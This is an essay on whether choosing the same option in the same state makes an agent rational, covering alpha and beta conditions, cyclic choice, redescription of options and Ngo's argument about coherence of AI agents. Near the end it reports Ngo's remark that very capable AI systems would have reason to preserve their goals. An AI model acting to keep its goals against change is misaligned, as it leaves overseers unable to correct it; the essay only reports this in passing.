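# Consistency and state-dependence of choice: is an agent that chooses the same option in the same state rational?

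## What does it mean to choose the same option in the same state?

By one of the least demanding definitions of rationality, an agent (anything that makes choices) is rational if it chooses the same option whenever it is in the same state and faces the same options. Some other definitions concern how the agent thinks or how well its choices turn out, but this one concerns neither. "Rational" has many meanings because economists developed most of rational choice theory, the study of what makes decisions coherent, and philosophers, psychologists and biologists have adapted it to their own purposes.

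Choosing the same option in the same state sounds like a very weak requirement, though what it rules out depends largely on what counts as a "state". People who start from consistent choice often reach the much stronger claim that the agent maximises a single quantity called utility. The main question here is how much of that claim follows from the requirement, and answering it requires a few terms.

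Suppose a keeper offers a captive animal nuts, grain and melon. Each food the animal can choose is an *option*, and the foods on offer at one moment make up the *menu*. The keeper always puts out two or three foods, so that the animal has a choice, which makes four possible menus. The animal's *state* is its condition and situation at the moment of choice, excluding the menu. For simplicity, there are only two states, hungry and thirsty. The keeper tries every menu in both states and records what the animal takes.

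| Menu | Hungry | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| nuts, grain | nuts | grain |
| nuts, melon | nuts | melon |
| grain, melon | grain | melon |
| nuts, grain, melon | nuts | melon |

A table like this is a *choice rule*, a function c(menu, state) that gives the chosen option for each menu and state. Here c({nuts, melon}, thirsty) = melon. The usual word for a choice rule is *policy* when one choice changes the state in which the agent makes the next. For example, eating salty nuts might make the agent thirsty.

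Now the requirement can be exact. Suppose the keeper watches for months, and write m(t) for the menu on occasion t, s(t) for the animal's state and x(t) for the food it takes. The animal is *state-consistent* if, for any two occasions t and t′,

m(t) = m(t′) and s(t) = s(t′) together imply x(t) = x(t′).

Equivalently, some choice rule c exists such that x(t) = c(m(t), s(t)) every time. If the animal was thirsty on both days but took melon over nuts on Monday and nuts over melon on Tuesday, one cell of the table would need two entries, so c could not exist. An animal fails the test only if a cell needs two entries. Another animal could fill the eight cells in a bizarre way and still pass, because the test never compares one cell with another. An animal can also take nuts in the morning and melon in the afternoon without failing, if it has grown thirsty in between.

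Decision theorists also use "state" to mean a *state of the world*, or state of nature, which is a fact the agent may be uncertain about, such as whether it will rain. Rot under a melon's skin is a state of the world in this sense, whereas thirst is a state of the animal. *Utility and rational decision-making* (Wahde, 2007), a chapter on choice in animals and robots, covers both ideas. It describes an animal's physiological state as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable the body must keep within limits, such as water or some nutrient. The physiological state and what the animal perceives together determine its motivational state, which is a point in another such space. Lines in this second space join points where the animal's tendency to do one thing, such as eat or drink, is equally strong. The animal may switch between eating and drinking where a line for one crosses a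 line for the other. Its behavior also moves the point, since eating makes it less hungry. A sound melon and a rotten one that look and smell alike leave the animal at the same point, so if it takes the melon both times, it has chosen consistently even though one melon was rotten.

The choices in each column of the table also follow a ranking, which state-consistency does not require. When hungry, the animal ranks nuts above grain and grain above melon, and every entry in the column is the highest-ranked food on its menu. A ranking is an *order of preference* if it is complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (if nuts rank at least as high as grain, and grain at least as high as melon, then nuts rank at least as high as melon). Experimenters can look for such orders directly. Schultz and colleagues (2021) describe an animal that picked one of two images by moving its eyes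 and received the reward paired with that image. It preferred a large drop of juice to a small one, the small drop to a morsel of banana, and, as transitivity requires, the large drop to the banana.

We can turn such an order into a *utility function* by giving higher numbers to higher-ranked options. For the hungry animal, nuts, grain and melon could get 3, 2 and 1, or equally 50, 7 and 0. The animal then chooses the option on the menu with the highest number.

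### McFarland's animals and robots

The same-state definition is associated with David McFarland, an Oxford animal behaviour researcher who treated animals as economic consumers and applied the same ideas to robots. He wrote *Intelligent Behaviour in Animals and Robots* (1993) with Thomas Bösser. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, they held that intelligent behaviour should be defined by its outcome, whatever the mechanism behind it; their examples include a moth's simple but effective hearing and a bee's navigation on a cloudy day. A definition in terms of states and choices suits that view, because an observer who can tell what state the animal is in only has to watch what it does.

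McFarland kept this view in later books. *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (McFarland, 2008) described two ways an animal might settle competing demands. In the hedonic account, the animal combines its feelings of pleasure and displeasure and adjusts its behaviour to get the best balance. In the automaton account, the adjustments are automatic, and the system is tuned so that they produce the best compromise. Both animals maximise something, the hedonic one explicitly and the automaton implicitly. *The Biological Bases of Economic Behaviour* (McFarland, 2016), written for students of economics, included utility functions for energy and nutrient, and a two-dimensional state space for the consequences of eating a particular food.

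So utility was in the picture throughout. How does one get to it from consistency? Wahde, who notes that McFarland and Bösser modelled simple behaviour selection in robots with quadratic cost functions (a cost being a utility with its sign reversed), gives the standard route. It goes through a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, and it has four premises, or axioms:

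- Ordering: the individual can say of any two outcomes which it prefers, or that it is indifferent, and remains consistent about this.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- The Archimedean axiom: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
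- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third outcome never reverses the preference between them.

These assumptions imply that there is a utility function u with u(A) > u(B) exactly when the individual prefers A to B. They also imply that the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Wahde defines a rational agent as one that takes the action with the higher expected utility.

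The word "consistent" does occur in the ordering axiom, but there it describes an individual who already has preferences between outcomes. The keeper's test needed only a record of foods taken. A reader who moves quickly from "always chooses alike" to "has consistent preferences" to "maximises utility" passes over several assumptions, and none of them is beyond dispute. Wahde himself points out that people with vague preferences may break ordering and transitivity. The Archimedean axiom has an awkward consequence too: someone who prefers two dollars to one dollar, and one dollar to death, must accept some small risk of death for the chance of the extra dollar. (Wahde adds that people do risk their lives daily by driving, to save time.)

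Building machines this way is also difficult in practice. St Johnston, a robotics researcher, reviewed McFarland and Bösser's book in *Tin men in pinnies* and doubted that their "utility theory approach" could cope with emergent functionality, meaning useful behaviour that arises from the interaction of simpler parts. He asked how a robot could assess the consequences of such behaviour. Wahde similarly objects that a designer who has to assign utilities by hand can't manage the task once there are more than a few behaviours, and he prefers to let an evolutionary algorithm find the utility functions. These objections apply to utility as a way of designing robots. They don't affect the same-state definition, because a robot can be state-consistent without assessing consequences.

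### Three meanings of "rational"

Alex Kacelnik, a behavioural ecologist at Oxford, distinguished three uses of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists apply the word to choices that come from sound reasoning, economists to choices that are consistent with one another, and biologists to behaviour that maximises fitness. He called these PP-, E- and B-rationality, after the disciplines.

The reasoning sense of rationality has the longest history. Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, quotes Charles Darwin, who thought rational action implied conscious knowledge of how means relate to ends. Bateson drops consciousness because nobody can observe or measure it in an animal, and requires only flexible, goal-directed information processing that uses representations of the world. Even this is hard to establish, since simple rules and learned associations often produce the same behaviour.

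In the economic sense, an individual is rational if its choices are compatible with maximising utility, however it reaches them. Nobody can measure utility apart from what people choose, so rationality has to be judged from the pattern of choices. The economist Amartya Sen denied that anyone could judge such a pattern without knowing what the chooser was trying to achieve. Bateson lists the usual hallmarks of rational choice, including transitivity and *regularity*, which means that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. A hummingbird violates regularity if it chooses a red flower over a yellow one 60 per cent of the time, but chooses the red flower 70 per cent of the time once a blue flower is added.

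Unlike utility, a biologist can in principle measure fitness without looking at the choices, by counting surviving offspring and giving due weight to those of relatives. In practice this is hopeless for a single decision. To learn how visiting one kind of flower affects a hummingbird's fitness, one would have to compare the lifetime reproduction of birds that fed on it with that of birds that fed on another. Behavioural ecologists therefore use substitutes that an animal could track while it feeds. The common one is net rate of energy intake, though for a small bird on a winter night the chance of surviving until morning may be better. As Bateson observes, these researchers start by assuming that animals ultimately maximise fitness, and their work does not test that assumption.

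State-consistency belongs with the economists' meaning of rationality. An agent can meet it without reasoning or prospering. An animal that eats a poisonous berry every time it is hungry is state-consistent. State-consistency is weaker than the economists' full notion because it doesn't require transitivity or regularity. It also applies separately to each state, which matters a great deal for animals because experimenters who ignore the state can mistake a change in an animal's condition for irrationality. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argued in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that some reported irrationality in animals arises from this mistake.

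### How a single cell can meet the requirement

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled creature that attaches itself to a rock and sweeps food into its mouth with hair-like cilia. It has no nervous system. When something noxious drifts in, it can keep feeding or respond in four other ways. In order from least to most energy used, it can turn away, reverse its cilia, contract and wait, or let go of the rock. It usually tries the responses that use less energy first, but the order varies, and sometimes it goes straight from turning away to contracting.

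This looks like judgement. Wahde describes a model, due to the psychologist John Staddon, that does without any. Feeding has a constant utility C. Each of the four avoidance responses has a utility U that changes according to

dU/dt + aU = bX,

where X is the strength of the noxious stimulus, and a and b are constants that differ from one response to the next. Each U behaves like a leaky bucket. Under a steady stimulus it fills towards the level bX/a, and when the stimulus goes it drains at a rate set by a. At every moment the cell does whatever has the highest utility.

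The menu is always the same five behaviours, and the state consists of the current levels in the four buckets. If exact ties are broken in a fixed way, the model always does the same thing at the same four levels, so it is state-consistent by construction. Its response to a given dose of poison can still change, and someone who recorded only the dose would call that inconsistent. In Wahde's simulation, the model cell first works through all four responses in order. Because the poison clears slowly, the buckets are still partly full when the next bout comes, and from then on the cell skips the milder measures and lets go at once.

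Wahde reports that the model fits the real animal quite accurately, but this is less certain because whoever runs the model also chooses the constants to make it fit. Even if the fit is poor, any mechanism whose present condition and surroundings determine what it does next will choose the same option in the same state, and many such mechanisms don't think at all. Wahde calls this rational behaviour without rational thought, and he reserves "intelligent" for agents whose utilities have been shaped appropriately by evolution or learning.

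### Three demands

The keeper's animal happens to satisfy three separate demands, which discussions of rationality often run together.

State-consistency is the demand that a choice rule c(menu, state) exist at all, so that no cell of the table needs two entries.

Requiring an order of preference within each state constrains each column as a whole. Every state must have a complete and transitive ranking of the options that determines the choice from every menu. The ranking may differ from state to state, as it does here, where the thirsty animal's ranking is the reverse of the hungry animal's.

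Requiring a *single quantity* across states means that one utility function, over a domain fixed in advance, must account for the choices in all states. Suppose the domain consists of the shortages of energy and water that remain after a meal. Nuts supply 4 units of energy and no water, grain 2 of energy and 1 of water, and melon 4 of water and no energy. The hungry animal starts out 6 units short of energy and 4 short of water, and the thirsty one 4 short of energy and 6 short of water. If each animal minimises the energy shortage squared plus the water shortage squared, the hungry animal chooses nuts, which leave a sum of 4 + 16 = 20, over grain (25) and melon (36). The thirsty animal chooses melon (20) over grain (29) and nuts (36). The same function therefore reproduces both columns of the table.

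## Does choosing alike in one state amount to having an order of preference?

Suppose the keeper has a second animal and tests it only when it is hungry. The animal takes nuts over grain, grain over melon, and melon over nuts. When offered all three, it takes nuts. It makes these same choices for months, so every cell in its hungry column has one entry and the animal is state-consistent. But no order of preference fits the column, because nuts would have to rank above grain, grain above melon, and melon above nuts.

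Choices that form a loop like this are *cyclic*. They are no harder to repeat than orderly ones, and a procedure that looks sensible can produce them. In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) retell the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's story of a Mr Jones, whose preferences among three properties form a cycle. Such a cycle could arise if he compared two properties at a time on cost, space and location, and preferred whichever was better on more counts. If the rankings from best to worst are A, B, C on cost, B, C, A on space, and C, A, B on location, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. In Raiffa's story an estate agent profits by charging Jones a little for each swap around the cycle, but Jones still gives the same answer whenever he faces the same two properties.

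With three foods, 6 of the 24 possible choice rules for a single state follow a strict order, which is a ranking from best to worst without ties. There are three menus of two foods and one menu of all three, and a rule specifies one choice from each menu, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 rules. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict orders, and each gives a different rule because any two orders disagree about at least one pair. Another 6 rules are cyclic, since the choices from pairs can form a cycle in two directions and any of the three foods can be chosen from the full menu. In the remaining 12 rules, the choices from pairs fit a strict order, but the choice from the full menu is not the food that wins both of its pairs.

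The gap widens quickly as options are added. Four options make six menus of two, four of three and one of four, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 64 × 81 × 4 = 20,736 rules but only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. With five options there are about 310 billion rules and 120 orders. State-consistency allows all of these rules, so on its own it does little to ensure that an agent has an order of preference. The counts don't measure how often real animals follow an order, since nothing makes every rule equally likely.

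### The condition that makes up the difference

For a rule that picks one option from every menu, a single extra condition closes the gap. Sen called it *alpha*, and it also goes by the names of Chernoff's condition, the contraction property and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that an agent who takes x from a menu also takes x from any smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols,

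if A ⊆ B, x ∈ A and x = c(B), then x = c(A).

The second animal violates alpha because it chooses nuts from the full menu but melon when offered only nuts and melon. It would violate alpha whatever it chose from the full menu, because it rejects each food in one of the pairs.

*Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) credits Sen (1971) with the theorem that such a rule follows an order exactly when it satisfies alpha. The proof is short for a finite set of options.

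A rule that follows an order satisfies alpha. If x ranks highest in B, it also ranks highest in the smaller menu A, so the rule chooses x from A too.

Now suppose that the rule satisfies alpha. Let x₁ be the option it takes from the set of all options. Remove x₁, and let x₂ be the option it takes from the rest. Repeating this until no options remain gives a list x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Take any menu A, and let xₖ be the member of A that comes earliest in the list. None of the options before xₖ is in A, so A is part of the menu from which the rule took xₖ. By alpha, the rule takes xₖ from A as well. The rule therefore takes the earliest-listed option from every menu, so the list is the order of preference we want.

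By the same argument, a keeper who could assume alpha would need to try only three of the eleven menus that contain two or more of the four foods. The keeper would start with all four and, after each choice, remove the food the animal took. *Measurable Systems and Behavioral Sciences* sketches a different proof, in which choices from pairs give the ranking and choices from triples show that it is transitive.

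When an agent can be indifferent between options, alpha has to cover the *permissible set* C(A), which contains every option the agent would be prepared to take from a menu A. If A is a smaller menu drawn from B, alpha requires that any option in C(B) that is also in A be in C(A). Sen's second condition, *beta*, concerns ties. If x and y are both in C(A), and B contains everything in A, then C(B) must contain both or neither. Beta always holds when every permissible set has only one member. When ties are possible, alpha and beta together are equivalent to having an order of preference, provided that the set of options is finite and we know the permissible set for every menu.

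Regularity, which the hummingbird violated once there was a blue flower, is the version of alpha for agents whose choices vary. In symbols, P(x, A) ≥ P(x, B) whenever x is in A and A is part of B, where P(x, A) is the probability that the agent takes x from A. If every probability is 0 or 1, regularity is the same as alpha. Neither regularity nor state-consistency implies the other. An animal that picks at random with equal chances takes nuts half the time when they are one of two foods and a third of the time when they are one of three. It satisfies regularity but isn't state-consistent. The cyclic animal is state-consistent but violates regularity, since adding grain to nuts and melon raises the probability that it takes nuts from 0 to 1.

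The theorem requires a choice from every menu. If the keeper puts out only pairs, no menu contains another, so alpha rules nothing out and the cyclic animal satisfies it. Economists ran into this difficulty with consumers, whose menus are the bundles of goods they can afford. Paul Samuelson wanted to base the theory of demand on what people buy instead of on utility. In 1938 he proposed the *weak axiom of revealed preference*: if a consumer buys bundle x when she could have afforded y, she never buys y when she can afford x. Bossert and Suzumura recount that this rules out cycles when there are two goods but not when there are more. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that also covers longer chains of choices. By then the economist Ian Little had argued that one must be able to explain consistent behaviour "without reference to anything other than behaviour", an idea Sen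 later attacked.

### The diner and the polite guest

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) discusses several cases in which a sensible person violates alpha by choosing differently when only options they didn't want are taken away. Alpha looks harmless because there seems to be no reason for removing those options to change the choice.

The oldest example comes from *Games and Decisions* (1957), by Duncan Luce and Raiffa. A customer in a restaurant can have steak or fish, and orders fish. The waiter then returns and says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer orders steak. This violates alpha, because he chooses steak from the four dishes but not when the choice is narrowed to steak and fish. But he has a good reason, because he doesn't trust a mediocre restaurant to cook steak, and in his experience only good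 restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

Sen describes a dinner guest who would like the last apple in the basket but takes nothing, because taking the last one is rude. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. If x is taking nothing, and y and z are taking one or the other apple, she chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. In another of Sen's cases, a person accepts an invitation to tea but stays home after learning that the host is also offering cocaine.

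Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate cases in which the menu carries information from cases in which the agent's own standard refers to the menu. The diner wants a well-cooked steak, and we can describe that without mentioning frog's legs; he just learns something about the cook from the longer menu. If we count his opinion of the kitchen as part of his state, then his state changes when he reads the longer menu, and his two orders belong in different columns of the table. The polite guest is harder to treat this way, because she learns nothing from the second apple, and whether taking an apple is rude depends on what else is in the basket.

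Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of judging consistency from choices alone is "essentially confused". In his argument, someone who knows only what the guest took calls her inconsistent, then withdraws the charge after learning about her manners. The record of her choices hasn't changed, so it couldn't have been enough to settle whether she was consistent. Two choices don't contradict each other as two statements can. They conflict only if we take them to serve some aim, which we have to learn from something other than the choices. In a 1996 chapter, *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?*, Sen allowed that economists have practical reasons for using conditions such as alpha, but thought that nobody could properly defend them without referring to something outside the choices, such as an aim.

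Both the diner and the guest could choose the same thing every time they faced the same menu, so these examples are compatible with state-consistency. They cast doubt on the inference from state-consistency to an order of preference.

### What counts as the same option?

Some theorists have tried to keep an order of preference by changing how we describe the choice. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) leave the options as they are but remove the prohibited ones from each menu. They write a norm as a list of pairs (S, w), each meaning that the agent must not take w from the menu S. The options that remain are admissible, and every menu must have at least one. A choice rule is then rational, given the norm, if there is a relation "at least as good as" such that, on every menu, the rule permits exactly those admissible options that are at least as good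 as every other admissible option.

The guest's norm forbids only taking y from {x, y}, so she takes x, the one admissible option. All three options are admissible on the larger menu, and she takes an apple because she prefers apples to nothing. A single ranking, together with the norm, explains both choices. If there are no prohibitions, the theory reduces to the ordinary one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that this makes the agent follow the norm without exception. Someone who adores mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango but politely leave the last pear. Bossert and Suzumura also place no limit on where the norm comes from, although they don't recommend inventing norms at will. We could give the cyclic animal a norm that forbids every option on each menu except the one it takes. Each menu would then have only one admissible option, and the animal would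 count as rational. Without separate evidence that an agent accepts a norm, any rule can count as rational under this method.

The alternative is to keep the menus and split the options. Perhaps "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different things to do. The extreme version writes the whole menu into each option, so that "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears" appears on only one menu. Alpha can't fail then, because no menu is part of another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore use a more flexible scheme, in which the theorist decides, for each option, which menus make a relevant difference to taking it. The ordinary theory applies if no menu makes a difference, while any rule passes if every menu does.

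Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, test redescription on another of Sen's guests, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the medium slice when there are three, but the small one when only the small and medium slices remain. We can redescribe her options as "largest", "next-to-largest" and "smallest" in the first case, and as "largest" and "next-to-largest" in the second. Baccelli and Mongin complain that such descriptions often save an axiom only by leaving it nothing to rule out. They ask whether decision theorists can build anything further on the new description, and find that in Sen's cases saving the axiom this way remains trivial even after attempts to do so.

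The philosopher John Broome faced the same problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to look like a coward. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" in two:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

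But if this is always allowed, transitivity rules out no preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky had already made much the same point about the axioms of utility theory in the 1970s. Broome answered that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice therefore has an order of preference if the fear of looking cowardly can justify a preference, because staying at home then counts as two different outcomes. Otherwise it is a single outcome and his preferences are cyclic.

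This lets transitivity rule out some preferences, but we have to decide which preferences are rational before we can apply it. Broome used this point against followers of David Hume who hold that any preferences are acceptable as long as they are consistent with each other.

Two other philosophers, Philip Pettit and James Dreier, tried to distinguish outcomes by what the agent cares about. Pettit argued that people want an outcome for its properties, so we should tell outcomes apart by the properties people care about. Decision theory can't identify those properties, and he thought everyday psychology had to. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he would prefer "home when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. If so, the comparison with mountaineering matters to him and his choices are reasonable. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational.

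Dreier's question is odd because it is about a choice nobody can face. Maurice can't stay at home instead of going to Rome when his only alternative is mountaineering. Dreier also assumes that the trouble lies between home and the mountains. Another traveller might have the same cycle because she loves both skiing and Rome but becomes homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem just as reasonable, but Dreier's question wouldn't reveal why. The keeper also can't ask an animal such a question.

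Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that Sen's point still holds after all these repairs, and they seem to be right. A theorist can repair the guest's choices only after learning that she cares about manners and what her manners are. They add that a violation of alpha always means that either the options aren't described as the agent sees them or the agent isn't coherent. An observer can never be certain which. Alpha is still useful, though. If the keeper has good reason to think that the animal cares only about the food it eats, a cycle shows that something is wrong with the animal or with that assumption, and the keeper can look for evidence about which.

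### Several orders for one rule

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, use more than one order of preference to explain a rule, using only the record of an agent's choices. A set of orders accounts for a rule if, for every menu, at least one of them ranks the option the agent takes highest on that menu. The diner's rule needs two orders of preference, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The explanation is better when the rule needs fewer orders.

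If a rule for choosing among N options doesn't follow a single order, N − 1 orders are always enough to account for it, in the sense that every choice is the highest-ranked available option in at least one of them. Some option b is not the agent's choice from the full menu. For every other option a, we can make an order with a first and b second. Whenever the agent takes an option a other than b, the order headed by a accounts for the choice. Whenever it takes b, the menu must lack at least one option, because the agent doesn't take b from the full menu. The order headed by a missing option then ranks b highest among those present.

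For the cyclic animal, let b be grain. The two orders are nuts > grain > melon and melon > grain > nuts. The first accounts for every choice except melon over nuts, and the second accounts for that one. So two orders can explain even a cycle. But the order in use changes when only the menu changes, so this explanation doesn't show that the animal has an order of preference in its hungry state.

Kalai and colleagues also proved that, as the number of options N grows, the share of rules that need fewer than N − 1 orders shrinks to zero. Rules that need only two orders for many options are therefore rare. But the number of orders can be a poor guide to how simple a rule is. Someone who always takes the second-best option has one ranking and a one-line procedure, but needs log₂N orders, rounded up, which is three for eight slices of cake and ten for a thousand wines. A voter who always picks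 the candidate in the middle of the political spectrum also follows a simple rule, but needs more than N − 6√N orders, which is over 9,400 for 10,000 candidates.

Conversely, a single order can account for the choices of a person who appears to have two motives. Suppose she does the most moral thing available unless even that falls below some moral standard, in which case she does what suits her best. Her order puts the options that meet the standard first, ranked by morality with ties settled by self-interest, and all other options below them, ranked by self-interest. If she instead abandons morality when the moral option would require too great a sacrifice, one order may no longer be enough. Kalai and colleagues admit that their method is crude, and that their explanation of the diner is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each order applies.

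*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) traces much of the past two decades' work on imperfectly rational choice to their paper. The models that the 2026 paper examines share a related weakness, because different preferences can fit the same choices.

### Ahmed's case against alpha and beta

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in *Rational choice* that a rational agent need not satisfy alpha or beta. He wants a definition of rationality that gives people a reason to care about being rational, so he counts an agent as irrational only if someone could show it that something is wrong with its choices by its own standards.

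His test uses sequences of choices whose result depends only on the agent. Draw the sequence as a tree T. Let T* be the set of all results the tree makes possible, and C*(T) the results the agent might reach by choosing at each step as it is disposed to. The agent is rational if, for every tree,

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

That is, its choices along the way never lead to a result it would have refused in a straight choice among all the possible results. Suppose a party guest who could have none, one or two glasses of wine would choose one, but always takes the larger amount when she has only two options. The host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, a second. She ends up with none or two, never the one she would have chosen from all three options. If she could foresee this, she would gladly let the host limit her to one glass.

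She violates alpha, but Ahmed shows that not every violation has this effect. For choices among final results, his test in effect requires that, however a menu is divided into smaller menus, the agent would take from at least one of them only options it would also take from the whole menu. The smaller menus may overlap but must together contain exactly the same options as the whole. If no smaller menu met this condition, someone could arrange the choice in two steps so that, whichever smaller menu the agent chose from, it might end up with something it didn't want.

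A moral example shows how beta can fail. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both of them, but either way your arms will be crushed. Many people think that you may do nothing or save both, but that saving only one would be wrong. If you couldn't save both, though, doing nothing and saving one would both be permissible. Adding the option of saving both makes saving one impermissible but leaves doing nothing permissible, which violates beta. This pattern passes Ahmed's test.

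For alpha, compare the keeper's cyclic animal with a third animal that differs from it in only one cell.

| Menu | Second animal would take | Third animal would take |
|---|---|---|
| nuts, grain | nuts | nuts |
| grain, melon | grain | grain |
| nuts, melon | melon | melon |
| nuts, grain, melon | nuts | nuts or grain |

Both animals have the same cycle, and both violate alpha. The second animal fails Ahmed's test. If we divide the full menu into nuts and melon in one part and grain in the other, it gets melon or grain, though it would take only nuts from the full menu. The third animal passes. However we divide the foods, at least one part contains grain, and from any menu containing grain it takes grain or nuts, both of which it would accept from the full menu. Ahmed agrees that it is odd to accept grain when melon is available but refuse it for nuts when melon is gone, but denies that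 this is irrational, since the animal can always get something it wanted.

Cycles can pass Ahmed's test only when the agent has some permissible set with more than one member. If an agent would take exactly one option from each menu, the test is equivalent to alpha. Suppose the agent takes x from B but something else from a smaller menu A that contains x. Divide B into A and a separate menu for each option outside A. The agent takes x from none of these menus, so it fails. Conversely, any division of B has a part that contains x, and if alpha holds, the agent takes x from that part and passes. By the theorem above, an agent that always takes exactly one option passes only if it has an order of preference.

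Ahmed's test excludes some patterns even when the permissible sets are larger. It requires that an option permissible on each of several menus also be permissible on the menu that combines them, a condition known as *gamma*. The test is weaker than that of the economist Peter Hammond, who required C*(T) and C(T*) to be equal. Ahmed imagines a committee that has three suitable candidates, removes the alphabetically last, and picks one of the other two at random. Hammond's condition rules this out because the removed candidate, whom the committee would have accepted, has no chance of being picked. Ahmed thinks the committee has nothing to regret, since it only wanted a suitable appointment.

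Whether this is enough for rationality depends on what we mean by the word. Ahmed doesn't claim that his definition covers everything people mean by it, and someone who thinks that preferences need reasons will still want to know why the melon should affect whether an animal takes grain. His definition also gives the keeper a new version of Sen's problem. Suppose the third animal takes nuts every time all three foods are out, although it would have been just as happy with grain. The keeper's records of the two animals are then identical, but only one passes Ahmed's test, and the keeper can't tell which without finding out what each would have been content to take.

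## What has to be included in the state?

The second animal's choices formed a cycle only because the keeper counted it as hungry every time. Suppose it was hungry when it took nuts over grain, cold when it took grain over melon, and thirsty when it took melon over nuts. The three choices would then belong in three columns of the table, and each column would fit some order of preference. Whether an agent looks consistent therefore depends on how finely the observer distinguishes states.

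Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. If we describe her state all evening as "dining out", her preferences form a cycle. But nobody would call her irrational, because eating dinner changed what she wanted. Even under this coarse description, she hasn't violated state-consistency, since she has faced each pair only once. She would have violated it if she had also chosen lamb over coffee at the start of the evening.

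### Coarse and fine descriptions

Let h stand for all the facts about an occasion except the menu, including everything that led up to the occasion. A description of states is a function D that gives each h a label, such as "hungry". An agent is state-consistent under D if it chooses the same option from the same menu whenever two occasions have the same label, D(h) = D(h′).

A description becomes finer when we split some of its states and merge none. This can remove violations of consistency but can't add any, because two occasions that share a state after the split must have shared one before it.

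Suppose the keeper offers nuts and melon twice a day for 30 days. If all 60 occasions are labelled as the same state, there are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs of occasions to compare, and the animal fails if its choices differ in any pair. If the label separates the 30 occasions when the animal was hungry from the 30 when it was thirsty, only 870 pairs remain. If the label includes the date and hour, no pairs remain, so the animal cannot fail. Requiring an order of preference within each state then rules nothing out either, because each state has only one menu, and any choice from a single menu fits some order.

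A sensible agent that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty looks inconsistent if the description of the state is too coarse to include hunger and thirst. But if the description is so fine that no state ever recurs, no agent could ever look inconsistent.

### Ngo's argument that states never recur

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that nobody ever returns to quite the same state. He was responding to a dispute about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility will do things that are plainly worse than some alternative it could easily find, and that strong enough optimisation should remove every violation a human could predict. Rohin Shah had objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and Ngo mostly agreed with him.

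Ngo pointed out that the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern concern preferences at a single moment between mutually exclusive outcomes, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about behaviour observed over time. To apply the axioms to such behaviour, we have to decide what counts as an outcome, and Ngo tried two definitions.

In one, an outcome is a snapshot of the whole universe at an instant. The agent is coherent if we can give each snapshot s a fixed value v(s) such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where

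U(s) = v(s) + max E[U(s′)].

Here s′ is the next snapshot, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over the actions available in s. Past events matter to such an agent only as evidence about the present or the future. In the other definition, an outcome is the entire course of the universe, so the agent's choices may depend on the past in any way.

Ngo compares the definitions using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may prefer histories that contain round trips. If outcomes are snapshots described only by the traveller's current city, the trip is incoherent as long as the traveller could have stayed put. Whatever values we give the three cities, the best is worth at least as much as their average, so in the long run the traveller would do better to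 stay there on reaching it than to keep paying fares.

Like Mr Jones with his three properties, the traveller could still be state-consistent by making the same move from each city every time. The trip is evidence only that no single quantity defined over cities explains the traveller's moves.

Ngo then raises several objections to using snapshots. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and people's goals can change, for instance through brain damage. He doesn't press this point against very capable AI systems, which would have good reason to preserve their goals. He gives more weight to the objection that snapshots rule out reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, but a snapshot of the world may contain no reliable record of whether anyone read it in an earlier year. Shah suggested the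 similar case of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who wouldn't be satisfied by playing only the final note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

Ngo's last objection is that the traveller never gets back to the original state. On returning to San Francisco, the traveller is slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip, and the sun has moved. If outcomes are exact snapshots, every choice is between outcomes that nobody has faced before, and no series of choices can reveal a conflict.

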